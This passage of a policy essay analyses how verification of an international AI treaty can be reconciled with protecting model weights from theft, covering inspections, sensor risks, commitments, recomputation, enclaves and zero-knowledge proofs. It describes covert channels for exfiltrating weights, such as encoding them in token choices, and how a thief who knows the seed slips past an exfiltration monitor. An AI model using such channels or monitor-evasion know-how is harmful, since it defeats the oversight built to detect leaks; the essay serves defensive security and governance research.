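Kerckhoffs's principle also assumes that the secret is easy to replace. A company can change a key soon after a leak, but it can't quickly move a campus, rewire a data centre or replace its engineers. Ordinary encryption protects weights only in storage and in transit, because chips have to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing could protect weights during use by keeping them inside a protected part of the chip, but RAND noted in 2024 that the versions for AI chips lacked protection against physical attack.

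The principle therefore supports disclosing the general scheme, such as which published security standard a site follows, and a party that refused to reveal even that would have a weak case. The principle doesn't justify handing over software versions, cabling plans or guard rosters, which would help a thief find where the scheme fails in practice.

### Fewer copies in fewer places

A company's security chief and a treaty verifier both want to limit the number of copies. Even at SL2, RAND considers it critical to centralise the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other controls depend on it. At SL3, several people, including a senior executive, have to approve each new copy, and the company records it. At SL4, the company also logs everyone who enters the protected area and keeps its monitoring logs on hardware that prevents editing.

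Scher and Thiergart reach a similar arrangement from the verifier's side. They ask how a verifier could monitor all use of a model, which requires knowing about every running copy. Of the approaches they consider, they find securing the weights in a few monitored places the most promising. In the strictest version, the weights would never leave the data centre where the company trained them.

Monitoring the building where a model is trained would make it easier to count copies of the weights. If monitoring begins before training and covers every way out, the verifier has good reason to believe the declared number. The method suits only new models. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that it would take one to five years to develop.

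The company and the verifier still worry about different culprits. RAND's controls are meant to stop outsiders and disloyal staff. A verifier also has to consider that the company's managers, or their government, might secretly copy the weights and falsify the log. Scher and Thiergart therefore want security that holds even against the developer, and suggest that states collaborate on it. Foreign experts would then learn a good deal about the defences. A smaller problem is that the logs contain the names of people with access. The company could replace the names with badge numbers and still let the verifier see how many people entered, when, and whether anyone made a copy.

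Concentration also makes each remaining site more attractive to thieves. In the earlier example, a company had twelve copies, each with a 2 per cent risk of theft in a year, and a 22 per cent chance of losing at least one. If it kept two copies instead, its overall risk would be lower unless the risk at each site rose above 11 per cent, nearly six times the original level. That seems unlikely if the company spends the money that once protected twelve sites on guarding two. Thieves would concentrate their efforts too, but they could no longer pick the weakest of twelve sites.

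The MIRI draft would let the central body require parties to consolidate their chips into fewer facilities, which would make inspection easier. But if several companies shared a site, a thief who broke in might steal all of their models. Security is a reason to keep few copies of each model, but it isn't a reason to store different companies' models together. A treaty could limit the number of sites per model without minimising the total number of sites, though inspectors would then have more places to visit.

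Sabotage or an accident would also do more damage if there were fewer sites. RAND recounts that armed soldiers broke into data centres across Myanmar during the 2021 coup. Commercial guards could hardly have stopped them. A company with a single site might lose both its model and its service. It could protect the model by keeping an encrypted backup elsewhere and dividing the key among several people, although the verifier would have to count that copy. To keep the service running, the company would need a second working site.

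The weights of popular products are the hardest to keep in a few places, because serving millions of users may take many data centres. Scher and Thiergart speculate that a small part of the model, such as one layer, could run only in a central monitored facility. Copies elsewhere, including stolen ones, would be useless without that part. But this works only if the missing part is very difficult to reproduce, and they list ensuring this among the obstacles. For now, it is much easier to limit the copies of unreleased models, which have few users and are often the ones thieves most want.

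## When verification itself opens a way to the weights

Verifiers and thieves need different facts because they have different purposes, but in an agreement between rivals, one government may have both purposes. The United States and China are the most likely leading parties to a treaty on advanced AI, and they are among the few states able to mount the operations that RAND ranks as most serious. RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a remark by an FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers.

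This affects how much harm a disclosure does. The earlier formula multiplied the loss *L* from a theft by the rise in its probability once the thief knows the disclosed fact. If the verifier and the thief are separate, the thief learns the fact only if it leaks. With a probability *q* of that happening, the expected harm is

*q* × *L* × (rise in the probability of theft).

A neutral body might keep *q*, the chance that a thief learns the declared fact, down to 5 per cent. If the recipient is the thief, *q* is 1 and the same declaration does twenty times as much expected harm. Confidentiality rules can keep outsiders from learning the fact, but the recipient already has it.

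A treaty could also give the rival a stronger motive to steal weights. The draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* caps training, so a country that was behind when the treaty took effect could no longer catch up by training. Stealing an older, stronger model would become one of its few remaining options. The risk of wrecking the agreement would deter some governments, but a careful thief may never be caught.

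Comparing the two lists misses a second risk. Even if a treaty requires only harmless facts, checking them can require access that opens a way to the weights. An inspector who walks through a building to check whether 20,000 chips ran one declared job also sees the cabling, the locks and the guards' routines, and could leave something behind.

### Inspectors in the building

Inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers with the register and trace cables. They can also pick a machine at random instead of accepting the one the host offers. These checks are hard to do from outside.

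People with physical access to a machine can usually get at the data on it. RAND warns that encryption alone does not prevent this, because an intruder can install a device that waits for a legitimate user to log in. In 2024, an ordinary-looking USB cable with a hidden remote-control chip cost $180.

One of the attack vectors RAND lists is organisationally approved access, in which some or all of an organisation's leaders knowingly let an outsider reach sensitive material, often secretly and for money. RAND's example is Carnivore, a tool the FBI used around 2000 to monitor internet traffic with court permission. Treaty inspectors, whom RAND was not writing about, would have the same advantage, because the guards would have orders to let them in.

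The traditional safeguard is an escort. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear arms control, representatives of the host accompany inspectors at all times. The MIRI draft adds that inspectors may not remove electronic storage devices or data from a training site. That would stop an inspector from leaving with the weights on a drive, but the clause does not mention what inspectors may bring in, so it would not stop one from planting a device and leaving it there. Read literally, the ban on removing data would also cover an inspector's notes of the compute total. A better clause would list the equipment inspectors may bring in and the few results they may take out.

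The draft would also let sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres, rely more on automated monitoring and admit foreign inspectors less freely. This makes the treaty easier for governments to accept, but it reduces physical access at the sites where a government could most easily hide a forbidden project. MIRI acknowledges that other parties might consider such differences in treatment unfair.

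The INF Treaty allowed each side's inspectors to watch the gates of designated former missile factories for thirteen years, but not to go inside. They could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile, and x-ray some of them. Inspectors at the edge of a data centre could measure its power use, heat and network traffic. MIRI thinks these measurements would provide some clues, but that ruling out forbidden training would probably also require cameras, chip features or people inside.

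### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, faced a similar problem. They wanted inspectors to be able to investigate suspicions at almost any site, including military bases and factories with trade secrets. They settled on managed access, which lets the host cover or withhold sensitive things if it answers the inspectors' question about compliance another way.

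Under the convention's annex on verification, the host may, for example, remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off its computers. It may have inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products, so that inspectors don't learn the recipe for a legal product. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation.

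The convention also assigns inspections to an international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), rather than to the accusing state. That state may send an observer only if the host agrees, and the inspectors record any refusal in their report.

These protections helped to persuade almost every state to join, and the OPCW has since carried out thousands of routine inspections. But the United States added protections of its own. When it ratified the convention, it ruled out sending samples abroad for analysis, and a 1998 law allows the president to refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. In the convention's first 25 years, no state requested a challenge inspection, the kind that follows an accusation. The record therefore shows that hosts will accept managed access for routine inspections, but there is much less evidence on whether they would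 trust it if a rival accused them and wanted to see a secret site.

Managed access would suit some checks on AI better than others. Inspectors could count chips and trace cables while the chips were idle, so a host could clear the weights from the chips' memory before inspectors arrived. But logging off the computers also hides what they were computing. An idle chip keeps no trace of last month's work comparable to the banned chemical a swab may find on a covered tank. To show what the chips did, the host would need to offer technical proofs instead of access.

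The challenge inspections in the MIRI draft are based on the convention's, but with different timing and voting rules. Under the convention, up to 108 hours can pass between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site. The draft would require access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. The shorter wait would make it harder to move thousands of chips, though a cheat could still delete a file in minutes. It would also leave an honest host less time to protect its secrets.

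The draft's voting rule favours the host country more than the convention's does. The convention's executive council can stop a challenge inspection only by a three-quarters majority, whereas the draft's Executive Council has to approve each one by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. This would protect both countries from spying disguised as a challenge inspection, but it would make these inspections least dependable in the two countries where they matter most.

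### Instruments next to the weights

Instruments such as cameras and power meters could do much of the inspectors' work. They can monitor chips continuously and, unlike inspectors, cannot be bribed. But installing them near the weights conflicts with RAND's advice for SL4. RAND would ban phones, laptops, USB sticks and other digital devices from the protected area around the weights and from anywhere near it, and would never give third parties access to that area. An inspector who brought a power meter into the area would break both rules. Staff would be told how to report suspected breaches, if necessary to the FBI when a senior company official was involved.

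The conflict depends partly on where the company draws the boundary. RAND allows the protected area to be anything from a single machine to a whole data centre. If a company keeps a finished model on one isolated server, it can allow the verifier's instruments in the rest of the building. During training, though, the weights are spread across the chips the verifier wants to measure, so no boundary can separate them.

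How much an instrument exposes depends on what it measures. A network tap samples the traffic between chips, which during training can include changes to the weights and sometimes the weights themselves. A power sensor records far less, but RAND notes that AI chips may leak information through their power use, temperature and sound. A reading averaged over a minute would probably be enough to show how hard a chip was working. But Baker and colleagues also hope to compare a chip's detailed physical signature with the work its owner declared, and finer measurements could reveal more to an eavesdropper.

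The proposal warns that, without strong precautions, someone could build hidden functions for espionage or sabotage into the devices. It suggests that all parties use the same simple, openly published design. The host would oversee manufacturing, scan the devices, take some of them apart, and limit how much each could send. Because a host that can open a sensor might alter its readings, the proposal relies on tamper-evident cases and random inspections to protect the verifier.

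Suppose the verifier delivers 1,050 sensors for 1,000 positions, and the host takes 50 apart at random. If 50 of the sensors contain a hidden transmitter, the host has about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one contains a transmitter, the chance is about 5 per cent, and a spy may need only one. The host can reduce this risk by deciding after delivery where each sensor goes. If only 20 of the positions are close enough to the weights to be useful to a spy, a single doctored sensor has about a 2 per cent chance of ending up in one of them.

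Limiting each sensor's output also helps, provided the sensors' combined output is limited too. At 1 kilobit per second, one sensor would take about 500 years to send the 2-terabyte file in the worked example, but a thousand colluding sensors would take six months. One sensor could still send a 256-bit decryption key in a quarter of a second.

### What happened to the UN's cameras in Iraq

Governments have reason to take hidden functions seriously. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The commission had few resources of its own, so governments lent it staff and equipment, and the United States flew a U-2 spy plane on its behalf. UNSCOM also listened in on Iraqi communications, with help from several governments, to find out how Iraq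 was hiding things from it.

In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in the Washington Post, citing US government employees and documents, that American intelligence had gone much further. UNSCOM had installed cameras at Iraqi sites, with relay stations to carry their signals to Baghdad. According to Gellman, the Americans who supplied the system hid antennas in the stations that picked up Iraqi military communications, and did not tell UNSCOM. American officials maintained that their support had served the inspections.

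If the report is right, neither Iraq's consent to the cameras nor the good faith of UNSCOM's leaders would have prevented the spying. Inspectors cannot vouch for equipment that they borrow from a government and do not fully understand. Coe and Vaynman treat Iraq's belief that the United States would exploit the inspections as a reason for its obstruction, and that belief was at least partly correct.

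UNSCOM did succeed at inspection. It destroyed large quantities of weapons, and in 1995 its investigations led Iraq to admit to a biological weapons programme it had denied for years. But Iraq was an unusual host because it had lost a war, was under sanctions, and could not bargain for the right to take the cameras apart. States negotiating an AI treaty could insist on that right, and the Iraqi case gives them good reason to.

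The scandal helped end UNSCOM. In March 1999 a Security Council panel chaired by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim recommended that intelligence flow only one way, from governments to the inspectors. UNSCOM's successor hired its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments. The MIRI draft, which cites UNSCOM as a precedent for using force against violators, would have information flow both ways.

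### Checkpoints and the draft's sharing rules

A verifier with a checkpoint can test the model itself instead of relying on the developer's description, but the same file is everything a weight thief wants. If the technical body asked for ten checkpoints during a training run, it would have ten complete copies of the model at successive stages.

Many of these copies would not be worth a major operation. At the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the earlier estimate gives a model with about 40 to 130 billion active parameters, far smaller than the one in the worked example. But the draft also counts further training of an older model as a training run. Suppose the company finished its 2-trillion-parameter model before the treaty took effect and later trained it for another 5 × 10²² FLOP. The added training would be within the limit for older models but above the reporting threshold, so the technical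 body could request a checkpoint. That checkpoint would contain the full weights of a model far above the limit for new ones.

What happens next depends on which clause applies.

| Article of the draft | Provision |
|---|---|
| IV | Inspectors may not remove storage devices or data from a training site |
| IV | A party gives the technical body checkpoints and the finished model on request |
| X | The technical body takes precautions to protect commercial and state secrets |
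| X | The technical body passes everything it receives or produces to the United States and China, unfiltered |
| XIII | Parties get no access to models they did not train, unless the owner grants it |

An inspector could not carry the file out of the building, but the technical body could have it sent. Article X would then seem to require the body to share it with both governments, while Article XIII would forbid sharing it without the owner's consent.

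MIRI probably intended Article XIII to prevail. The sharing clause lists declarations, monitoring data and inspection results as examples, but not checkpoints. A lawyer could also argue that a specific ban overrides a general duty. But the clause covers any other information relevant to compliance, and the technical body may want a checkpoint precisely because it is relevant, so each side in a dispute would have a clause to cite. Article XIII protects only models, with no equivalent protection for training code and data. Officials may review these on site, however, in which case the technical body might never hold a copy.

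The draft could exempt weights, code and training data from its sharing clause. There is a reasonable argument for sharing without a filter, because MIRI expects the United States and China to insist on reaching their own conclusions, and either might suspect a central body of covering up a violation if it withheld evidence. But neither government would need the weights to check a compute total, and the draft could still let both see the results of every test and how the testers obtained them.

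The technical body could also test checkpoints without taking them away. Article XIII already allows tests at monitored chip clusters, which could include the host's own. Baker and colleagues describe a suitable arrangement, in which the verifier supplies and operates the computers that run the tests so that it can trust the results. The host controls the room around them, supervises the operators and limits what leaves. Any storage that had held the weights would have to stay behind or be destroyed. The host would still be letting a rival's machines into its building, but it would control any connection they had to the outside.

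### The treaty body's archive

The technical body's archive would be worth breaking into even if it held no weights. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on comparing three streams of information: what states report, what its own inspections find, and other material such as open sources and tips from governments. An AI treaty body would benefit from the same method, but a thief who broke into its archive would find the sources already compared, with declarations matched to inspection results and many of the errors corrected.

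Krawec considers, among other records, a hardware inventory for each data centre, listing its chips, processors, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. Companies would send it in confidence to a central authority, as states send their declarations to the IAEA. Krawec thinks confidentiality might make developers more willing to take part, but rates the idea as hard to achieve for now because no such authority exists. A state with a stockpile of secret flaws could use the inventory to find data centres with equipment it knows how to attack.

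Intelligence services have targeted bodies of this kind. In October 2018 the Dutch defence ministry announced that it had caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's network that April. They had parked a car full of Wi-Fi hacking equipment beside its headquarters in The Hague. Russia denied the accusation. Intruders have also broken into large government archives. RAND describes how attackers based in China used a subcontractor's stolen login to get into the network of the US government's personnel office, a breach that affected tens of millions of security clearance records.

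RAND's rule for suppliers would be a sensible minimum for the treaty body. From SL3 upwards, any supplier that could reach a company's sensitive material must be as secure as the company. The treaty body would therefore need to be as secure as the best-protected developer that reports to it. If a company protects its network plans at SL5 and sends a copy to an archive at SL3, a thief will target the archive. The MIRI draft requires "robust security practices" without setting a level.

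Keeping records for less time would also help. If thieves had a 3 per cent chance of breaking into the archive each year, a record kept for ten years would have a 26 per cent chance of being exposed, while one deleted after six months would have a chance of about 1.5 per cent. Long storage mainly endangers information that changes slowly, such as building plans, network layouts and training methods.

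But a verifier has good reason to keep old records, because a new method of analysis or a defector may reveal years later that a declaration was false. The host could store the detailed records itself, under a seal that both sides can check, while the treaty body kept only its conclusions and a commitment that would expose any later change to the files. A thief who broke into the treaty body's archive would then find very little. The verifier would have to accept the risk that a host with something to hide would destroy the records. Their loss would not prove the original violation, but the treaty could make the loss itself a violation.

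## Proving facts about weights without handing over the details

An inspector who reads a company's training code will remember it, but software can be designed to keep only the result of a check. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that both sides can read such a program beforehand and confirm that it keeps and sends nothing else. The weights, code and data could then stay under their owner's control while the verifier received only answers. The techniques for doing this range from a calculation that takes minutes to proofs that are not yet practical for a large model.

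### Committing to a file

The cheapest technique is the commitment, the identifying code that a declaration could include for each model. For the 2-terabyte model in the worked example, it would go like this:

1. The company picks a long random number *r* and puts *r* and the weights *W* through a public hash function, which turns any file into a short code. With the common function SHA-256, the code *c* = *H*(*r*, *W*) is 32 bytes long.
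2. The company gives *c* to the verifier and keeps *r* and *W*.
3. Before a test, the company loads *r* and *W* onto computers that both sides have checked. These repeat the calculation, and the testers go ahead only if the result is *c*.
4. Once the model is in service, inspectors pick a machine that is running it and repeat the calculation on the weights there.

The verifier holds a 32-byte code, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. Changing a single bit of the weight file produces a completely different code. The company would need roughly 10³⁸ attempts to prepare a harmless model and a dangerous one with the same code.

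The random number *r* prevents anyone from checking a guess against the hash. Suppose a company committed to its number of chips, and the verifier knew that the number was below a million. Without *r*, the verifier could hash every number up to a million and see which one matched. Nobody could guess 2 terabytes of weights, but without *r*, a thief who had bought a file from a criminal could hash it to find out whether it was genuine.

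A match proves that the tested file and the deployed file are the same, and that the file already existed when the company handed over the code. But the company could commit to one model and keep another on a drive, so commitments don't help verifiers count copies.

A commitment also covers only one exact version of the model. Compressing the model or training it for another day changes the code, so the company would have to make a new commitment each time. It can make commitments easier to check by hashing the file in blocks of 1 megabyte and then combining the codes in pairs until one is left. The example's file has 2 million blocks, and 21 codes, or 672 bytes, are enough to show that a given block belongs to it. Further training usually changes nearly every block, so inspectors could detect it by checking a few blocks chosen at random.

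Step 4 is the weak one because a machine the host controls could calculate the right code from a stored copy while running a different model. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research suggests running the model on protected chips that can confirm which weights they are using. Verifiers could also check the work the machine has done.

### Re-running a sample

In recomputation, the company keeps a record of every job and gives the verifier a commitment to each record. The verifier picks jobs at random, and trusted computers rerun them. These could be the verifier's own machines in a room the host controls, as Baker and colleagues propose for tests. The weights would then stay on site, and only a yes or no would leave it.

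If a fraction *f* of the jobs is misdeclared and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

For *f* = 1 per cent and *k* = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The total number of jobs makes practically no difference, whether it is a million or a billion. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks would give about the same chance of detecting misreporting of 0.1 per cent of records.

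Sampling works well against large violations, which take up many records, but it is nearly useless against a violation that takes up only one. If a company sent its weights abroad in a single transfer, and that transfer was one of 10 million records, checking 300 records at random would have a 0.003 per cent chance of finding it.

The formula also assumes that every check gives the right answer. If a false record passes half the time, the chance of detection with 300 checks falls to 78 per cent. And if 0.1 per cent of honest jobs fail because of hardware faults or rounding, 300 checks of an honest company have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Computers round as they add, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order in which a chip adds the numbers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore requires the hashes of the records to match exactly, but the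 recalculated numbers to match only approximately. Baker and colleagues think that companies could make finished models run in an exactly repeatable way, for example by recording the random numbers and using whole-number arithmetic.

Checking training takes more storage and computation than checking ordinary use. The training run in the example adjusted the weights 340,000 times, and a verifier can re-run part of it only from a saved checkpoint. Saving a checkpoint after every adjustment would take 680,000 terabytes. Saving one after every hundredth adjustment would take 6,800 terabytes, but each check would have to repeat 100 adjustments, and 300 checks would repeat about 9 per cent of the run. That would keep about 1,450 trusted chips busy for three months.

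A dishonest company could also invent records that pass the checks. Baker and colleagues describe one trick in which the company joins pieces of different training runs and presents them as one. Only the joins are wrong, so a random sample would probably miss them. In another, the company hides the finished weights in the training data, and the "training" code copies them out. Countermeasures include making the company start from random weights that it didn't choose, setting the order of the data at random, and testing whether each checkpoint has memorised the data just used to train it. By 2025, researchers had tested these defences only to a limited extent, and new tricks may get round them.

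Sampling also cannot find a job that the company left off the list. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose tapping every cable between the data centre and the outside world. Their device would hash all the traffic and send the verifier only the hashes. The verifier could later pick any hash and require the company to produce the data behind it in a protected facility. A company could still do secret work inside the building, but it could not send the results out through the cables without creating a hash that it would have to explain.

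### Green lights and warheads

Nuclear inspectors have wanted yes-or-no answers for decades because a warhead's radiation reveals a good deal about its secret design. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on equipment for checking plutonium from dismantled weapons, but they never put it into service. A detector would take measurements behind an information barrier, a sealed unit that showed inspectors only a green or red light. Green meant that the object contained weapons-grade plutonium above an agreed mass.

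The host had reason to fear that the sealed unit might store the measurements, and the inspectors had reason to fear that it might show green whatever it measured. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a check that never records the secret.

The inspectors fire neutrons through a warhead they already accept as genuine and through one they want to check, and detectors behind each warhead count the neutrons that get through. Suppose 300 neutrons should get through at a certain point. The host secretly preloads the detector there with a count of 700, so a genuine warhead brings it to 1,000. The host preloads the other detectors to reach the same total, so the inspectors see 1,000 everywhere, apart from random noise. If the second warhead is a fake that lets 350 neutrons through at that point, the count there is 1,050. To stop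 the host from adjusting the detectors to suit a fake, the inspectors decide at random which set of detectors goes behind which warhead. A host who cheats has an even chance of getting away with it once and about one chance in a thousand of getting away with it ten times.

Researchers later tested the method on metal cubes and could tell different arrangements apart. Like a commitment, the method shows that an object matches a reference but not that no other warheads exist.

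### Zero-knowledge proofs for models

Glaser and his colleagues borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For an AI model, the statement might be that the file behind commitment *c* produced a certain answer to a certain question. The company's computer would produce the proof alongside the answer, and the verifier could check it on an ordinary machine. Neither side would need a trusted cluster or a special chip.

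These proofs are too slow to be practical for now. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports that proofs for models the size of Llama 2, which are much smaller than the model in the worked example, take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. At 1,000 seconds per token, a 500-token answer would take almost six days. Proving the arithmetic for the 17 trillion tokens in the example's training run would take one prover more than 50 million years, even at 100 seconds per token.

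Proofs that need less computation give up some secrecy or certainty. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the company commits to its model and to every intermediate value in a calculation, and the verifier asks to see a few of those values. The verifier also has to know the model's architecture. A company might accept those disclosures for an old model, but probably not for its newest one.

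### Secure enclaves

Confidential computing relies on a secure enclave, a part of the chip whose memory stays encrypted so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate for it. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with that key. Each party uploads its data only if the signed hash matches that of the program they agreed on.

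Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used an enclave to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on secret questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark. AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute, handled the questions. The setup was meant to hide the questions from Google and the weights from AVERI. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5 per cent and found legal agreements and code review a bigger burden. The technique has advanced considerably since a 2024 pilot, which tested the long-outdated GPT-2 on five rows of data.

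The test still falls well short of what a treaty would need. It ran on a single H100, whereas the worked model needs at least 25. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), enclaves are better suited to limited checks on one chip than to a full training run of a leading model. Google also found it too difficult to remove all its proprietary code, so AVERI had to accept some software that nobody outside Google could inspect. Because Google supplied the cloud service and signed the enclave's reports, AVERI had to trust the company whose model it was testing.

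Physical attack is a more serious problem for a treaty. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks published in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which someone fits a small device between a computer's memory and its socket. Both work because the same data at the same memory address always looks the same once encrypted. A lasting fix requires new hardware. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), chip designers have tended to give up resistance to physical attack for speed. That makes sense for a cloud company, which keeps strangers out of its buildings, but under a treaty the building's owner may be the attacker.

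The risk from an attack on the enclave depends on where the enclave is. If it is in the host's data centre, the weights are no more exposed than before, but the host could read the verifier's secret test questions or forge the results. If it is at a site the verifier controls, the verifier could extract the weights. The host's data centre is therefore the safest location for the owner of the weights, but the verifier has the least reason to trust results produced there.

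### What works with existing hardware

Harack and colleagues, a team led from Oxford, are more optimistic about current chips than Baker and colleagues. They think the enclaves already built into some leading chips could be rolled out quickly to cover an important part of AI computing. In their scheme, the company's chips would produce commitments to the data and code they used. The company would later bring the originals to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded together, where programs would check them against the rules. In a second version, new network hardware would produce the commitments instead of the AI chips.

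In their RAND paper, Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the current enclaves. They cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a highly certified Intel security chip in 2020. They also cite Intel's count of 55 flaws in its own and AMD's protective technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. They therefore consider separate monitoring devices more promising, although these also need years of work.

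The two teams' views are closer than this suggests, and Miles Brundage worked on both studies. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable if states introduced them immediately but verifiable after five years of serious effort, assuming that both sides would inspect the hardware and keep watching it. Harack, writing alone in 2026, said that enclaves were probably good enough for commercial models but that it might be foolhardy to rely on them against the United States or China. The best weights are commercial products, but they are also the ones those two states would most like to steal, so Baker's caution seems the better guide for a treaty between the two countries.

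Progress since then has been modest. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented a way to run its models in enclaves, and that Google did not offer one through its main service for Gemini. Cankaya and colleagues have designed their traffic device and simulated it in software. The simulation handles about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits. They expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* expected to publish its first design profile in late 2026 and to support working prototypes later.

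### Catching weights hidden in answers

One kind of check would help the verifier and the company's security staff equally. A thief who controls a server can smuggle weights out in the server's answers to customers. A language model gives probabilities for the next token, and the software uses a random number to pick one. A thief could instead encode the weights in these choices, for instance by picking the most likely token for 0 and the second most likely for 1, and the text would still read normally.

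The defence is to generate the random numbers from a seed fixed in advance. A second, trusted machine with the same weights and seed should then produce the same tokens, so a thief can only send a message by using different ones. In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* found that this cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5 per cent of the maximum, so a theft that would have taken about a day would take more than 200 days.

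For a treaty, the same comparison shows that the model in service is the one the company declared. The comparison also catches faults, which gives companies a commercial reason to install it. Unlike a security team, which only has to worry that someone has taken over the server, a treaty verifier has to consider that the company itself may be cheating. The company must therefore not be able to change the seeds afterwards or control the trusted machine.

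Rounding causes false alarms here too. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that between 0.4 and 1.75 per cent of tokens differed on honest servers, and that 41 to 87 per cent of answers contained at least one difference. An alarm triggered by a single suspicious token went off on nearly all the honest traffic. Their monitor instead combines evidence across answers in a score that starts at 1. It multiplies the score after each answer, by more than 1 if the answer contains a difference that rounding does not easily explain, and otherwise by 1 or slightly less. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 200. The score does not tend to rise on honest traffic, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is below 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs.

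On all four models tested, the monitor caught a thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knew the seed could hide the message in near-ties, where rounding might have changed the token anyway. The monitor always caught such a thief on one model at 0.026 bits per token, but on another it never did within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token.

Whether a leak this small matters depends on how much text the company produces. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 200,000 chips that each generate 2,000 tokens a second. The table applies their estimates, and the 0.03 bits that got past the monitor, to the 2-terabyte file and a 256-bit decryption key.

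| Hidden route | Rate | Time for the weights | Time for the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, at 0.1 bits per token | 40 megabits a second | 4.6 days | Under a second |
| Answers, at 0.03 bits per token | 12 megabits a second | 15 days | Under a second |
| Number of data packets sent in each 10 milliseconds, on one link | 1.9 kilobits a second | 270 years | Under a second |
| Faked hardware failures | 1.2 kilobits a day | 35 million years | 5 hours |

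The first two rows show the worst case, in which the thief controls every server and collects every answer. A thief who could collect only 1 per cent of the answers would need 460 days at the higher rate. Companies could also close much of this gap by making their models' output exactly repeatable, and Cankaya and colleagues note that DeepSeek has released software that does this with little apparent loss of speed. None of these limits is low enough to protect a 256-bit key, so the company has to keep the key away from the machines that answer customers.

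### What still leaks

The verifier learns something beyond the answer even from a perfect check. A trusted cluster has to be big enough to hold the model, so the cluster's size and the time it takes to re-run a job both give a rough idea of the model's size. If the traffic device produced one hash per megabyte, the number of hashes would show how busy the data centre was, which would help with collateral inference. The treaty could reduce these leaks by requiring clusters of a standard size, results reported on fixed dates, and one hash per second whatever the traffic.

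Several yes-or-no answers together can reveal more than each does alone. If a verifier knows that a model took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and can ask whether the total is above any figure it chooses, it could find the total to within 2 per cent with seven questions by halving the remaining range each time. The treaty should therefore fix the questions as well as limit the answers to yes or no.

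Test questions are harder to fix in advance, because a company that knows them can prepare its model to pass. Some may also contain dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. But if the host can't read a test, it can't be sure that the test isn't designed to extract secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agreed program could let the test query the model but not read individual weights. The host can also limit how much information the program releases. A single pass-or-fail verdict on 300 checks releases at most one bit, while reporting each result separately releases up to 300 bits, enough in principle to encode a decryption key.

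When a check fails, somebody has to find out why. If the next step is to let foreign experts examine the code and weights, a verifier that wanted that access would have a reason to produce false alarms. It would be safer to repeat the check on a second machine first, with the host's own experts watching, and to give foreign experts access only if it still fails.

### Who builds the equipment

All these methods except the purely mathematical ones depend on hardware, and the last section showed how attackers can get in through a monitoring device. Trask and colleagues say that an enclave is trustworthy if the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer are unlikely to conspire against its user. A British institute testing an American model can reasonably assume this. But a Chinese verifier would have to believe that Nvidia, Intel and the US government would not work together against it, and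 an American verifier would have to believe the same about Huawei and the Chinese government.

Inspecting the chips would not be enough. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods, from design to factory, for confirming that a chip contains only what it should, and finds that no single method is sufficient. Harack and colleagues add that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it.

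Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid the problem by having each side use processors it trusts. A passive splitter, a piece of glass with no electronics, divides the light in an optical cable so that both sides receive the same signal. The verifier's processor calculates the hashes, and the host's processor checks that only hashes leave. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to one before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two, so neither side can steer the result. The design works only if data can't leave the building another way, such as through a hidden radio or a signal sent along the power lines.

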